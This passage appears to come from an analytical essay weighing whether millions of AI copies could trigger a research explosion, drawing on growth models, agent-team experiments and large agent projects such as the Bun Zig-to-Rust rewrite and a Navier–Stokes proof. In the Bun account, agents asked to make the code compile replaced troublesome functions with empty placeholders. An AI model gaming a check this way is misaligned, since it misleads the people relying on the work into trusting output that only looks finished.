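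The rest may come from scale. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of the transformer, the kind of language model nearly all current systems use, and the older LSTM. At the smaller scale they tested, the transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as the LSTM. With 30 times as much compute, it was 26 times as efficient. They extended the trend to the largest recent training runs and estimated a total gain of more than 20,000-fold from all the changes they studied. Nearly all of that gain came from the switch to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

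If that is right, much of what looked like a steady stream of discoveries was the growing payoff from two old ones as companies bought more chips. Copies working on fixed hardware would not get that payoff. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case:

capability = the smaller of algorithm quality and training compute × training compute

If training compute is 100, raising algorithm quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising algorithm quality further, from 100 to a million, adds nothing unless training compute also increases.

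There are several reasons to be cautious about Gundlach's result. The largest training runs in the projection used 100,000 times as much compute as any in the experiments, and the team took its figure for better data from other papers instead of testing it. The result also implies a gain of only about 2.2-fold a year, well below Ho's guess. Cunningham and colleagues add that researchers may have found so many large-scale methods because they expected more chips every year. A company that expected no more chips would look for methods that suit the ones it has, as university laboratories already do.

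Ho now thinks a software explosion is less likely than he did before. He puts the chance of a 100,000-fold software gain in one year at about 15 per cent, near the bottom of Davidson's range of 10 to 40 per cent for nearly the same event.

### Compute and people at four companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) is the best attempt to measure whether research labour can replace experimental compute. It uses 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year.

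Their method starts from the fact that computing became far cheaper over the decade while AI researchers became more expensive. A company that can easily use one in place of the other should respond by buying much more compute for each employee:

compute per employee = constant × (wage ÷ price of compute)^σ

As before, σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. Suppose the price of compute halves while wages stay the same. If σ is 0, compute per employee doesn't change. If σ is 1, it doubles, and compute's share of the company's budget stays the same. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and compute takes a larger share of the budget.

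Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate of σ is 2.58, so halving the price of compute would lead companies to use six times as much of it per employee. By this measure, compute and labour are strong substitutes, and a huge number of copies could make up for a shortage of chips.

Their second version replaces raw compute with the number of experiments near the scale of the company's largest models. Those models grew faster than chip prices fell, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages. The estimate of σ is then −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, the value for perfect complements. If σ is zero, a million extra copies would add nothing without more large experiments.

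The two versions use the same companies and years and differ only in what counts as an experiment. Davidson's best guess for ρ is between −0.2 and 0, which corresponds to a σ between 0.83 and 1. This range falls between the two versions' estimates of σ.

Neither result is solid. The companies don't publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that OpenAI's experiments used about nine times as much compute as its final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio doesn't matter if the true ratio was constant, but if it changed over time, it would distort both results, especially the second. The staff numbers include salespeople and managers, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites.

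The baseline estimate is also sensitive to how compute prices are calculated. When Whitfill and Wu used another method, σ fell from above 1 to 0.89. They describe this result as qualitatively similar, but in their model, an explosion with σ below 1 requires ideas to become easier to find as technology improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

Which version is closer to the truth depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Forethought notes that before training GPT-4, OpenAI accurately predicted some of its properties from models that used less than a thousandth of the compute. But Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don’t look good at large scale."

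### Greenblatt's argument from past growth

Ryan Greenblatt argues against a tight compute bottleneck by pointing out that compute for AI research has grown far more than the number of researchers. If the two were strong complements, researchers should by now be the scarce input, and adding more of them should help a great deal.

A sceptic who assumes that compute and labour are in balance today gets a much lower limit on the speed-up from extra labour than one who assumes they were in balance years ago, before compute outgrew labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that compute has grown 1,000-fold and labour 10-fold since the two were in balance. With ρ = −0.4, the manufacturing estimate that sceptics use, the formula for the pace of progress in the section on growth models gives a speed-up of about 6-fold from ten times as much labour and a maximum of about 144-fold from unlimited labour.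 If the inputs were still in balance, the speed-ups would be about 2.4-fold and 6-fold.

But companies don't divide their research budgets as if researchers were severely scarce. In this example, a company that spent its money well would put about 86 per cent of its research budget into staff, but Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up only about a third of the cost of developing a model. One explanation is that compute and labour are not strong complements, which would support the many-copies scenario. The other is that a useful experiment now needs so much more compute that compute never became plentiful, as in Whitfill and Wu's second version. In that case, Greenblatt's argument fails because the number of useful experiments has grown much more slowly than the number of chips.

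### Is today's loop strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues put several of these estimates together to ask whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. They measure capability with Epoch AI's general index of benchmark scores, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The condition is

r × rise in research productivity per index point × 6.5 > 1

They set r at 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been tripling each year. The 6.5 comes from past models, whose scores rose by about 15 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. A one per cent rise in compute therefore adds 0.065 points, and they assume that a one per cent rise in algorithmic efficiency adds as much. For the loop to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research one per cent more productive, so each full point must raise research productivity by about 15 per cent.

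To estimate the actual figure, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Studies at the start of that period did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster. More recently, staff at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. Spread evenly over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9 per cent per point. A gain of 15 per cent per point would have required productivity to rise almost 12-fold.

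By that calculation, the loop is a little over half as strong as it needs to be. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technology writer Naam (2026) uses the same model but concludes that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself.

Most of this difference can come from how much AI helps researchers. Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold gain very likely an overestimate. They also apply it to all research effort, although faster engineers don't make experiments run faster. The table shows the effect of using a twofold gain, the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, and of applying the gain only to the third of costs that goes to researchers.

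| Gain in staff productivity over 16 points | Share of research effort it applies to | Gain per point | How much stronger the loop must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4-fold | all | 9% | 1.8 times |
| 2-fold | all | 4% | 3.6 times |
| 4-fold | one-third | 3% | 5.3 times |
| 2-fold | one-third | 1.4% | 10.7 times |

The last two rows cover almost exactly Naam's range. For further support, he cites OpenAI's data, which he reads as showing that AI can automate only short pieces of the research process.

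The loop would be stronger if efficiency is growing 10-fold a year, as Ho guesses, and research effort is still tripling. That would make r 2.1 and lower the threshold to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent estimate. But research effort may now be more than tripling each year, which would lower r again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

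The 9 per cent is also an average. If productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the gain per point would have been about 6 per cent at first and 17 per cent recently. Cunningham and colleagues think the figure is rising. *Iron Makes Iron* reports that METR's assessment of November 2026, made after both calculations, found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in pace.

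### From gradual growth to a millionfold jump

All these estimates come from periods when research effort grew gradually. American programming grew by about 7 per cent a year, and at that rate a millionfold increase takes two centuries. OpenAI and Anthropic have been doubling or tripling their staff each year, but even at that rate a millionfold increase would take 13 to 20 years. During those years researchers would build better tools, train newcomers, divide into specialties and get more compute. A company that switched on a million copies would lack most of these advantages at first.

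Past growth rates also reveal only r, which is λ divided by β, while λ itself matters most for a sudden jump in research effort. An r of 1.2 could mean that λ is 0.3 and β is 0.25, or that λ is 0.9 and β is 0.75, and steady growth would look the same in both cases. But if research effort suddenly rose a millionfold, progress would at first be 63 times as fast in the first case and about 250,000 times as fast in the second. Past growth can't show where Trammell's ceiling lies, either.

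Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025) that experts disagree so much mainly because they lack strong evidence. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute, then compare the teams' progress. Doing this with human researchers would be expensive, so they propose using AI agents instead.

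## Experiments on groups of AI agents

Premise 2, that an owner can divide work among copies and recombine the results, is unusually easy to test. Anyone with access to a model can run one, ten or a hundred copies on the same task and compare the results, which depend heavily on how the copies work together. In the simplest arrangement, each copy tries the whole task alone and someone keeps the best answer.

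### Repeated attempts

If one copy has a 1 per cent chance of solving a problem, the chance that 100 independent copies all fail is 0.99^100, or 37 per cent. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore 63 per cent.

But a 1 per cent success rate on a test is usually an average over many problems. Suppose the copies have a 2 per cent chance on half of the problems and no chance on the other half. The average is still 1 per cent, but 100 attempts at each problem would solve only about 43 per cent of the problems, and no number of attempts could solve more than half.

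| Attempts per problem | Every problem at 1% | Half at 2%, half at 0% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

After ten attempts the two cases look nearly the same, so a small trial gives little warning of a limit further on.

Someone or something also has to recognise the right answer. A program can do this for a formal proof or for code with good tests. But suppose a reviewer accepts every right answer and 5 per cent of the wrong ones, and each attempt has a 1 per cent chance of being right. Out of 100 attempts, the reviewer accepts on average one right answer and about five wrong ones. Out of 1,000, the reviewer accepts ten right answers and about fifty wrong ones. Only about one accepted answer in six is right in both cases, so the owner needs a better reviewer rather than more copies. A majority vote wouldn't help much,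 because an answer that turns up once in a hundred attempts wins only if nearly all the wrong answers differ from one another.

### Shared errors

These calculations assume that the copies fail independently, which copies with the same weights often won't. When copies answer the same question and the owner averages their answers, a standard formula from statistics gives the effect:

effective number of independent copies = number of copies ÷ (1 + (number of copies − 1) × correlation)

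A correlation of 0 means that one copy's error doesn't help predict another's, and a correlation of 1 means that all the errors are identical. At a correlation of 0.1, ten copies carry as much information as 5.3 independent ones, 100 copies as much as 9.2, and 1,000 copies as much as 9.9. Even a million copies carry less than 10 independent ones would, because averaging removes the mistakes peculiar to each copy but not the mistakes they share. If a developer could lower the correlation to 0.01, 1,000 copies would carry as much information as 91 independent ones.

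The formula doesn't apply to copies that do different jobs. A thousand copies can translate a thousand chapters even if they all misread the same idiom. Shared errors matter most when copies check one another's work or choose which research ideas to try.

### Teams on a fixed budget

Copies that talk to each other can do more than repeat the same attempt, but talking uses tokens. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested whether the benefit justifies the tokens used. They compared single agents with four kinds of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the strongest of which were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each team had up to four agents and the same total token budget as a single agent. In the first kind of team, the agents worked separately. In the second, a lead agent assigned and checked the work. In the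 third, the agents debated until they agreed. The fourth combined a lead agent with some direct discussion among the agents.

The table gives a single agent's average success rate on each of six tests, and how the worst and best kinds of team compared.

| Test | Single agent | Worst kind of team | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 57% better | 81% better |
| Web research | 32% | 35% worse | 9% better |
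| Office tasks | 63% | 11% worse | 6% better |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 19% worse | 2% better |
| Software repair | 52% | 15% worse | 2% worse |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 70% worse | 39% worse |

Teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents on average, but the results varied greatly. In financial analysis, one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at the effect on operations. A single agent had to do these in turn and ran out of budget before it had looked widely enough. In Minecraft, a single agent took three turns to look up the recipe for a stone wall, move the stone and make the wall. A team had one agent research the recipe, which took one step to look up, and another check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

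Kim and colleagues also found that teams tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. This finding held up best under their statistical checks, though debating teams still did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent succeeded 63 per cent of the time. If the rule is right, better models will gain less from teamwork on today's tests. But their owners will presumably give them harder work, and the rule gives no reason to expect that teams won't help there.

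The study reports that teams of separate agents amplify errors 17.2-fold, compared with 4.4-fold for teams with a lead agent. These figures are estimates, based on the agents' transcripts, of the extra work that coordination failures cause. The share of tasks that failed rose much less, from 53 per cent for single agents to 63 per cent for teams of separate agents, and hardly at all for teams with a lead agent.

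The separate agents also had no way to recognise a right answer. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, so their poor results don't show that repeated attempts fail when somebody can check the answers.

To explain why teams go wrong, Kim and colleagues use an earlier classification by Cemri and colleagues, who identified 14 ways in which agent teams fail. The main categories are poor specification of the task, agents working at cross purposes, and inadequate checking. In Kim's transcripts, teams with a lead agent forgot something established earlier in the job in 8 per cent of cases, compared with 16 to 25 per cent for single agents. More elaborate arrangements introduced other mistakes. Agents misread messages or took on conflicting tasks in 12 per cent of cases when a team had both a lead agent and direct discussion between agents, compared with 2 per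 cent when it had only a lead agent.

A Stanford study found a similar result on text-only tasks. According to The Decoder's *New Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, the researchers tried four models and five kinds of team on two tests of multi-step reasoning. With equal compute, a single agent almost always did at least as well as a team. The researchers attribute this to information lost whenever one agent hands work to another. Teams did better when the researchers badly corrupted the input text, and they helped weaker models more than stronger ones.

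Both studies examine how to use a fixed amount of compute, whereas in the many-copies scenario the owner's compute keeps growing. Kim's token budget was also tiny, averaging 4,800 per attempt. METR's tests of GPT-5 suggest that an agent needs at least 20 times as many tokens to do an hour of human work. Four agents that share 4,800 tokens have 1,200 each, which leaves little for thinking after they have read one another's messages.

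A team can look far better than a single agent when the budget is not fixed. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) describes Claude Research, an Anthropic product in which a lead agent sends others to search for information. It scored 90.2 per cent higher than a single Claude Opus 4 on Anthropic's own research test but used 3.75 times as many tokens, so its score per token was about half as high. However, a single agent might not have been able to make good use of the extra tokens, because models have trouble with very long texts. If a job has five separate parts of 20,000 tokens each, a single agent doing them in order has 100,000 tokens in its memory by the end, while five agents doing one part each have only 20,000.

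### The size of a team

Several experiments have found a best team size, and it was never large. In a side test with up to nine agents, Kim and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven, while debating teams of the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro did best with fewer. They also fitted a curve to the number of turns a team takes, which predicts roughly three times as many turns for ten agents as for five. From this they infer a hard limit of three or four agents when the budget is fixed, which seems inconsistent with the best size of seven in their own test.

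*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports on teams of agents that built applications. The number of tokens used per agent fell as teams grew to about eight agents, then rose. Dividing a fixed job among more agents would have kept reducing each agent's tokens, so beyond eight, the extra coordination must have used more tokens than the smaller shares of work saved. These results measure only token use, and larger teams may still have built better applications or finished them sooner.

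Bug's *Može li biti previše AI agenata?* describes the "Flag Game", in which each agent sees only part of a national flag and the group has to agree on the country. The game ends when at least 85 per cent of the agents give the same answer for three rounds in a row, or when they run out of steps. Researchers at NTT Research and Harvard found that groups of 16 agents did best. Smaller groups had too little evidence, and larger ones split into camps whose members kept confirming one another's guesses. The agents started with different information, so their shared errors came from the discussion.

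The best size for a group of agents depends on who has to talk to whom. Eight agents who all talk to each other form 28 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. If the 1,000 instead work in groups of ten, with the 100 group leaders also meeting in groups of ten and the ten leaders above them meeting as one group, they form only 4,995 pairs. Firms and armies are organised in layers for much the same reason. But a discovery may then have to pass through several agents before it reaches one that can use it, and any of them may leave out the important part.

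### Two million agents on a social network

MoltBook, a social network, is at the other extreme of size. More than two million AI agents post and comment there without a shared task. In *Superminds Test*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) planted agents on the network that looked like ordinary members but posted problems with known answers.

First they posted 2,158 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test of expert knowledge. Two of the models that commonly run MoltBook's agents, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, answer 7.0 and 15.7 per cent of these correctly on their own. The network got 0.14 per cent right, mostly because 98.4 per cent of the posts received no comments. On the 35 questions that received comments, the discussion produced the right answer for 8.6 per cent, while the two models on their own got 14.3 and 20.0 per cent right. About three-quarters of the comments were superficial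 or irrelevant.

The next test needed only school arithmetic, but the planted agents scattered the necessary facts over several comments. For example, one comment might give the number of basketball games a girl played each year and another the points she scored in each game. The network's agents ignored 93 of the 103 problems. When they did try to solve one, they succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts. Finally, the researchers posted a number and asked for the next one in a sequence. Of the 50 posts, 35 got no reply, and only 6 of the 17 replies to the rest gave the correct number.

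A huge number of agents with no common purpose produced less than one of them could alone, and the arithmetic test suggests that this was mostly because they didn't take part, not because they didn't understand. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence emerges automatically from a large number of agents. It is much less relevant to the many-copies scenario, in which an owner would tell the copies what to work on and could make them read each other's results.

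### Agents that build on each other's results

The best evidence for teams comes from *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026). The agents had no assigned roles, worked on the same problem at the same time, and could leave notes and files for one another in a shared folder. The researchers compared the team's result with the best result from the same number of agents working alone.

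The first test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of problems designed to be unlike anything a model has seen. A team of Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved as many tasks as about four times that number of agents working independently, and the advantage grew with team size. Success rates reached only 8 per cent, but teams reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

The other two tests used teams of four. In one, agents had to pack shapes made of joined squares as tightly as possible. The Claude Opus 4.6 team scored 0.922, compared with 0.893 for the best of four separate agents and 0.894 for the previous record. In the other, a machine-learning problem, agents had to write the smallest program that could recognise handwritten digits. The GPT-5.6 Sol team wrote a 1,957-byte program with 99.4 per cent accuracy. The best program by a separate agent was 3,160 bytes, and the best human entry was 2,461.

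A simple example shows how sharing can have such a large effect. Suppose a problem takes two discoveries in sequence, and each agent has a 10 per cent chance of making each. An agent working alone makes both 1 per cent of the time, so at least one of ten separate agents solves the problem 9.6 per cent of the time. If the ten share the first discovery as soon as anyone makes it, the team has a 65 per cent chance of making each discovery and a 42 per cent chance of making both. It would take 55 separate agents to do as well. Twenty sharing agents would match 147 separate ones, so the advantage grows with the size of the team, as it did in the experiment.

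The example works only if the agents can tell that the first discovery is progress. If they can't, they may all follow the same wrong lead. This fits Park and colleagues' finding that separate agents could do better when there was no clear measure of progress. They found that separate agents could also do better when compute was limited.

This helps reconcile their results with Kim's. Kim's teams had to divide a small budget, while Park's had plenty of compute and a score they could use to check whether an idea had worked. Much AI research also allows this kind of check, since a researcher can measure whether a change makes a model train faster. But recognising handwritten digits is a far smaller problem than training a leading language model, so an agent can try a new idea on it quickly and with little compute.

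### Speed and ability

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) argues that adding agents mainly gets many jobs done sooner, while the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He finds that the gains measured in experiments with 100 agents are far smaller than models of an intelligence explosion assume. When he extends the curves to a billion agents, the gap grows to many orders of magnitude. He finds it hard to imagine even billions of copies of today's models making one breakthrough after another on the hardest problems.

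Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5, the largest improvement came from going from one agent to ten, with much smaller gains after that. With a two-hour limit, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller groups caught up when they had more time.

The same article gives Ord's estimate of the parallelization penalty, λ, for groups of GPT-5.6 Sol agents. His estimate is between 0.5 and 0.7, about the same as economists' estimates for human teams. At those values, 100 agents use 4 to 10 times as much compute as one agent to do the same job.

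A λ of 0.5 to 0.7 is compatible with the growth models, many of which already assume something similar. Part of the gap that Naam finds may arise because his curves describe how hard a problem agents can solve, while λ describes how fast research goes. The research loop can speed up even if groups of copies solve only problems that one copy could eventually solve alone, because a better method found sooner goes into the next model sooner.

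Speed and ability are also not entirely separate. If a customer needs a result in two hours, an agent that takes 20 cannot do the job. Even with unlimited time, an agent may lose track of its earlier work and fail where a team succeeds. The task that only Park's teams could solve is direct evidence against a strict version of Naam's claim, though it is a single task.

Naam's argument is stronger where the next step in research needs an idea that no copy can have. If nobody can break that step into smaller ones and check them separately, a million copies will fail at it just as one would. It is hard to say how often AI research reaches such a point, and Naam himself considers conceptual breakthroughs the harder question. He admits that there is less experimental evidence than he would like, and applying results from about 100 agents to a billion means extrapolating by a factor of ten million.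 His conclusion also concerns copies of today's models. The blog Noahpinion, which republished his essay, remarks that the argument may not matter much while models keep improving so steadily.

Noam Brown, who leads much of OpenAI's public discussion of agent teams, holds a position between the two. Understanding AI reports that he doesn't expect such teams to make AI research 100 times faster any time soon, but doesn't rule out their making it three times faster. If λ is 0.6, a 3-fold speed-up takes about 6 times as many agents and a 100-fold speed-up about 2,200 times as many. Companies can already run that many agents, so the parallelization penalty alone wouldn't justify Brown's caution, but the time spent waiting for experiments to finish could.

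### Agents trained to cooperate

Most of these experiments used models that developers had trained to work alone, and people wrote instructions giving each copy a role. The instructions for Claude Research, for example, named a "citations subagent" and specified how many agents to start for each kind of question. Epoch AI argued in August 2025 that this method wouldn't last. It compared such instructions to "let's think step by step", a phrase users added to prompts to get better answers until developers trained models to reason without it. Epoch expected developers to train models to decide for themselves when to start more copies, how to divide a task and what to do when two copies try to change the same file.

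OpenAI has since moved in that direction. Brown said in interviews in September 2026 that the company sometimes trains its models alongside other agents, gives them tools to message each other and encourages them to reach goals together. He called this very difficult, because earlier reasoning models had learned to think alone and messages from other agents disrupted their reasoning. He has said little about how OpenAI overcame this, except that the models became more general and more powerful.

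Training of this kind could plausibly remove several of the failures above. An agent that loses reward for pointless delegation should learn to build the Minecraft wall by itself. An agent that gains reward when the group succeeds has a reason to answer a question that MoltBook's agents would have ignored. But training can't remove serial steps, so Amdahl's law would still limit how much adding agents speeds up the work.

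The effect of training on shared errors is less clear. Copies that learn to agree quickly might agree on a mistake, and Understanding AI warns of groupthink in large groups. A developer could instead reward a team for trying different approaches. Mixing existing models doesn't seem to be enough. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on web research. Those with a lead agent scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, and debating teams gained just 2 points, mostly because of their stronger members.

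The newer results don't settle how much cooperative training helps. Ord's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, which came out well after the models in Kim's study, falls in the usual range for people. But Park's gains appeared with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 as well as with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a shared folder and a clear score may have mattered more than any special training. OpenAI credits 10,000 agents with solving a famous mathematics problem, but ran no smaller group for comparison. To isolate the effect of training, a developer would have to test the same model before and after it, with equal compute, in groups of several sizes. If training raised results by the same proportion at every size, larger groups would be no more worthwhile than before, and the many-copies scenario depends on the gain increasing with group size.

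### Trammell's proposed experiment

In Trammell's proposed experiment for finding the parallelization ceiling, groups of agents of different sizes would have the same amount of time to work on a shared problem, such as making NanoGPT, a small language model, train more efficiently. After finding the size at which extra agents stop helping, the researchers would improve the agents' coordination tools and repeat the experiment to see how much that size had increased.

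When adding agents brings diminishing returns, it is hard to tell whether the agents are badly coordinated or the remaining improvements are harder to find. A larger group finds the easy improvements sooner and then has to work on harder ones. Suppose that in a week ten agents cut NanoGPT's training time by 20 per cent and 100 agents cut it by 30 per cent. Either cause could explain the larger group's smaller gain per agent.

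One solution is to compare how long each group takes to reach the same result, so that all the groups face problems of the same difficulty. If ten agents need eight days to cut training time by 20 per cent and 100 agents need two, ten times as many agents have worked four times as fast, which makes λ about 0.6. If 1,000 agents also need two days, the group has probably reached the ceiling.

The researchers would also have to decide how much compute the agents get for their own experiments. If every group gets the same amount, each agent in a large group can test very little, so the result will partly reflect a shortage of compute. This version suits a research loop on fixed hardware. If compute for experiments grows with the group, the result depends more on coordination and applies better to a company that can keep buying chips. Running both versions would show how much of the slowdown comes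 from the compute shortage and how much from coordination.

Experiments on a small model are short, which makes them convenient but also unrepresentative. Some improvements that work in small models fail in large ones, and a ceiling measured on experiments that take minutes could be far too high for research that depends on training runs lasting several weeks. The agents' training data may also include earlier improvements to NanoGPT, in which case their first gains would come from memory. Starting from the best published version would reduce that problem.

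The cost is moderate by the standards of AI companies. By the earlier estimate, an agent with most of its input cached costs about $7 an hour. At that rate, running groups of 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 agents for a week would cost about $1.3 million in total, excluding chips for their experiments. Running each group five times to average out luck would bring that to $6.5 million. A single group of a million agents would cost nearly $1.2 billion for a week.

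## Large projects done by many agents at once

Companies have already used large groups of agents on real projects, some far bigger than these experiments. These projects give some idea of what kinds of work many agents can finish together.

### Translating half a million lines of code

Bun is a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. Its co-founder Jarred Sumner now works for Anthropic, whose coding tool Claude Code relies on Bun. In May 2026 he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. Rust prevents many of the memory errors that kept causing bugs in Bun. According to the account he wrote for Bun, the translation took 11 days and about 50 workflows, which are scripted loops that hand out tasks to agents. At the peak, 64 agents ran at once.

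In a typical loop, one agent translated a file, two more looked for errors in the translation, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the new code, not the translator's reasoning, because an agent tends to approve code it wrote.

Sumner spent about three hours working out translation rules with Claude and tried them on three files before starting on all 1,448. For most of the 11 days, he read the agents' output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. For example, two minutes into the first full run, agents were undoing one another's work, so he barred them from using the commands that caused this. Later, when he asked them to make all the code compile into a program the computer can run, they replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. A new rule for the reviewers stopped that within hours.

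Bun's tests were written in a third language, so they worked on both the old and new versions. They make more than a million checks, and the new version passed them all on six kinds of computer before Sumner adopted it. His team has since fixed 19 faults that the translation introduced. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026) asks why anyone should trust these tests to vet a million lines of unreviewed code when they missed so many bugs in the old version. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Bun, but his objection to relying on the tests is sound, because passing them shows only that the two versions behave alike in the cases they check. However, Sumner also relied on the AI reviewers and, after the switch, on 11 rounds of security review.

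The tokens cost about $165,000 at list prices, with 92 per cent of the input coming from the cache. Sumner estimates that the work would have taken three engineers about a year. At 2,000 hours per engineer, that is $27.50 per hour of human work replaced, compared with the $50 to $100 that Epoch AI gives for an hour of an engineer's time. The figure depends on Sumner's estimate and leaves out his time and the later repairs, but it is some of the better evidence for premise 1.

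Anthropic (2026) explains that this kind of project divides well because agents can work on thousands of files at the same time, the old code specifies what the new code should do, and each failed test becomes an agent's next task. The first attempts to compile Bun's new code produced about 16,000 errors, which the workflow divided among the 64 agents. Compiling took minutes, so Sumner had it run once for all the agents instead of letting each start its own.

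A project doesn't need to start with good tests. Mike Krieger, also at Anthropic, used hundreds of agents to turn a Python program into 165,000 lines of TypeScript over a weekend. He had Claude write a script that ran the old and new versions through seven realistic situations and compared the results. He also threw away two complete translations before keeping the third, which few managers could afford to do with human programmers.

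### Ten thousand agents on one proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had long wanted to know whether a smooth three-dimensional flow always stays smooth, a question that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) claims that such a flow does not always stay smooth. In the proof, a fluid starts at rest, a smooth outside force acts on it, and its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

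The group that found the proof had about 10,000 agents running at once. They ran on an internal model more capable than GPT-6 Astra, which was OpenAI's leading public model at the time. The group finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then took another 17 hours to write the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check each logical step.

People steered the work at several points. OpenAI's researchers began on 1 September, after hearing rumours that somebody had solved two Millennium problems. They set agents to work on all the open ones, with separate groups looking for a proof and a disproof of the Navier–Stokes conjecture. Nearly 100 agents then solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, in about 50 hours. The researchers took this to mean that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, so they moved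 agents to it from the other problems and gave them the Euler solution. Later they used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them on, including to the group that succeeded.

This resembles the earlier example of a problem that takes two discoveries in sequence, where agents gain a great deal by sharing the first, except that here people helped decide which discoveries to share. While working on Navier–Stokes, the agents sent 2.7 million messages and wrote about 130 billion tokens, or about one message for every 48,000 tokens, so they did most of their thinking between messages. Agents can also coordinate when nobody has planned it. METR reported that about 1,200 of them exchanged messages in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

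OpenAI executives put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The software developer Simon Willison calculated that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI used on all the problems would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public price. At that price, the tokens used on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million, but nobody outside OpenAI knows what the internal model costs to run.

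Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reported the problem as solved. Science News' *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy* more cautiously reported that, as of September 2026, Lean had confirmed the proof but mathematicians were still working through its 166 pages. Lean's check makes a mistake in the logic unlikely. People still have to check that the statement in Lean means the same as the official problem, and understanding why the proof works may take them much longer.

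Its origins are in dispute. The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster, of New York University, and Levent Alpöge, of Anthropic, had been working together on closely related problems. In a statement quoted by Scientific American, Buckmaster alleged that rumours of their method reached OpenAI before it gave its model the problem. OpenAI agrees that a rumour prompted its effort, but says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before it was published. It also says it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of OpenAI products helped to improve its models, though it thinks this unlikely. It points out that the proofs differ considerably, and that the pair solved a version of the Euler problem with an outside force while its agents solved one without.

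Outsiders can't settle this without seeing the training data. But even on OpenAI's account, the agents' success was partly due to other people, because a rumour that problems of this kind had been solved is useful to anyone deciding whether to spend millions of dollars on one.

### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

Successes like this one are weak evidence of how often agents fail. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) therefore gave five models the same 68 problems, which were all unsolved in August 2026. The mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised each of them. Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, chose ones he considered difficult and important. A model had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, without human help, in one attempt of up to 72 hours and $300. The agent could start helpers, but the test mainly measures what one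 agent can do and what further attempts add.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems, and the other four models, including Claude Fable 5.1, solved none. Epoch AI, which ran the test, then made more attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and different set-ups.

| | Fixed budget | All attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved | 2 of 68 | 5 of 68 |
| Cost | about $20,000 | over $220,000 |
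| Cost per problem solved | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

Spending eleven times as much yielded two and a half times as many solutions. Some of the extra money went on solving the same problems again, so a more careful search might have done better. One of the three additional problems dates from 1931, and Erdős called it perhaps his first serious problem. GPT-6 Astra disproved his conjecture for $405, slightly too much to count under the fixed budget.

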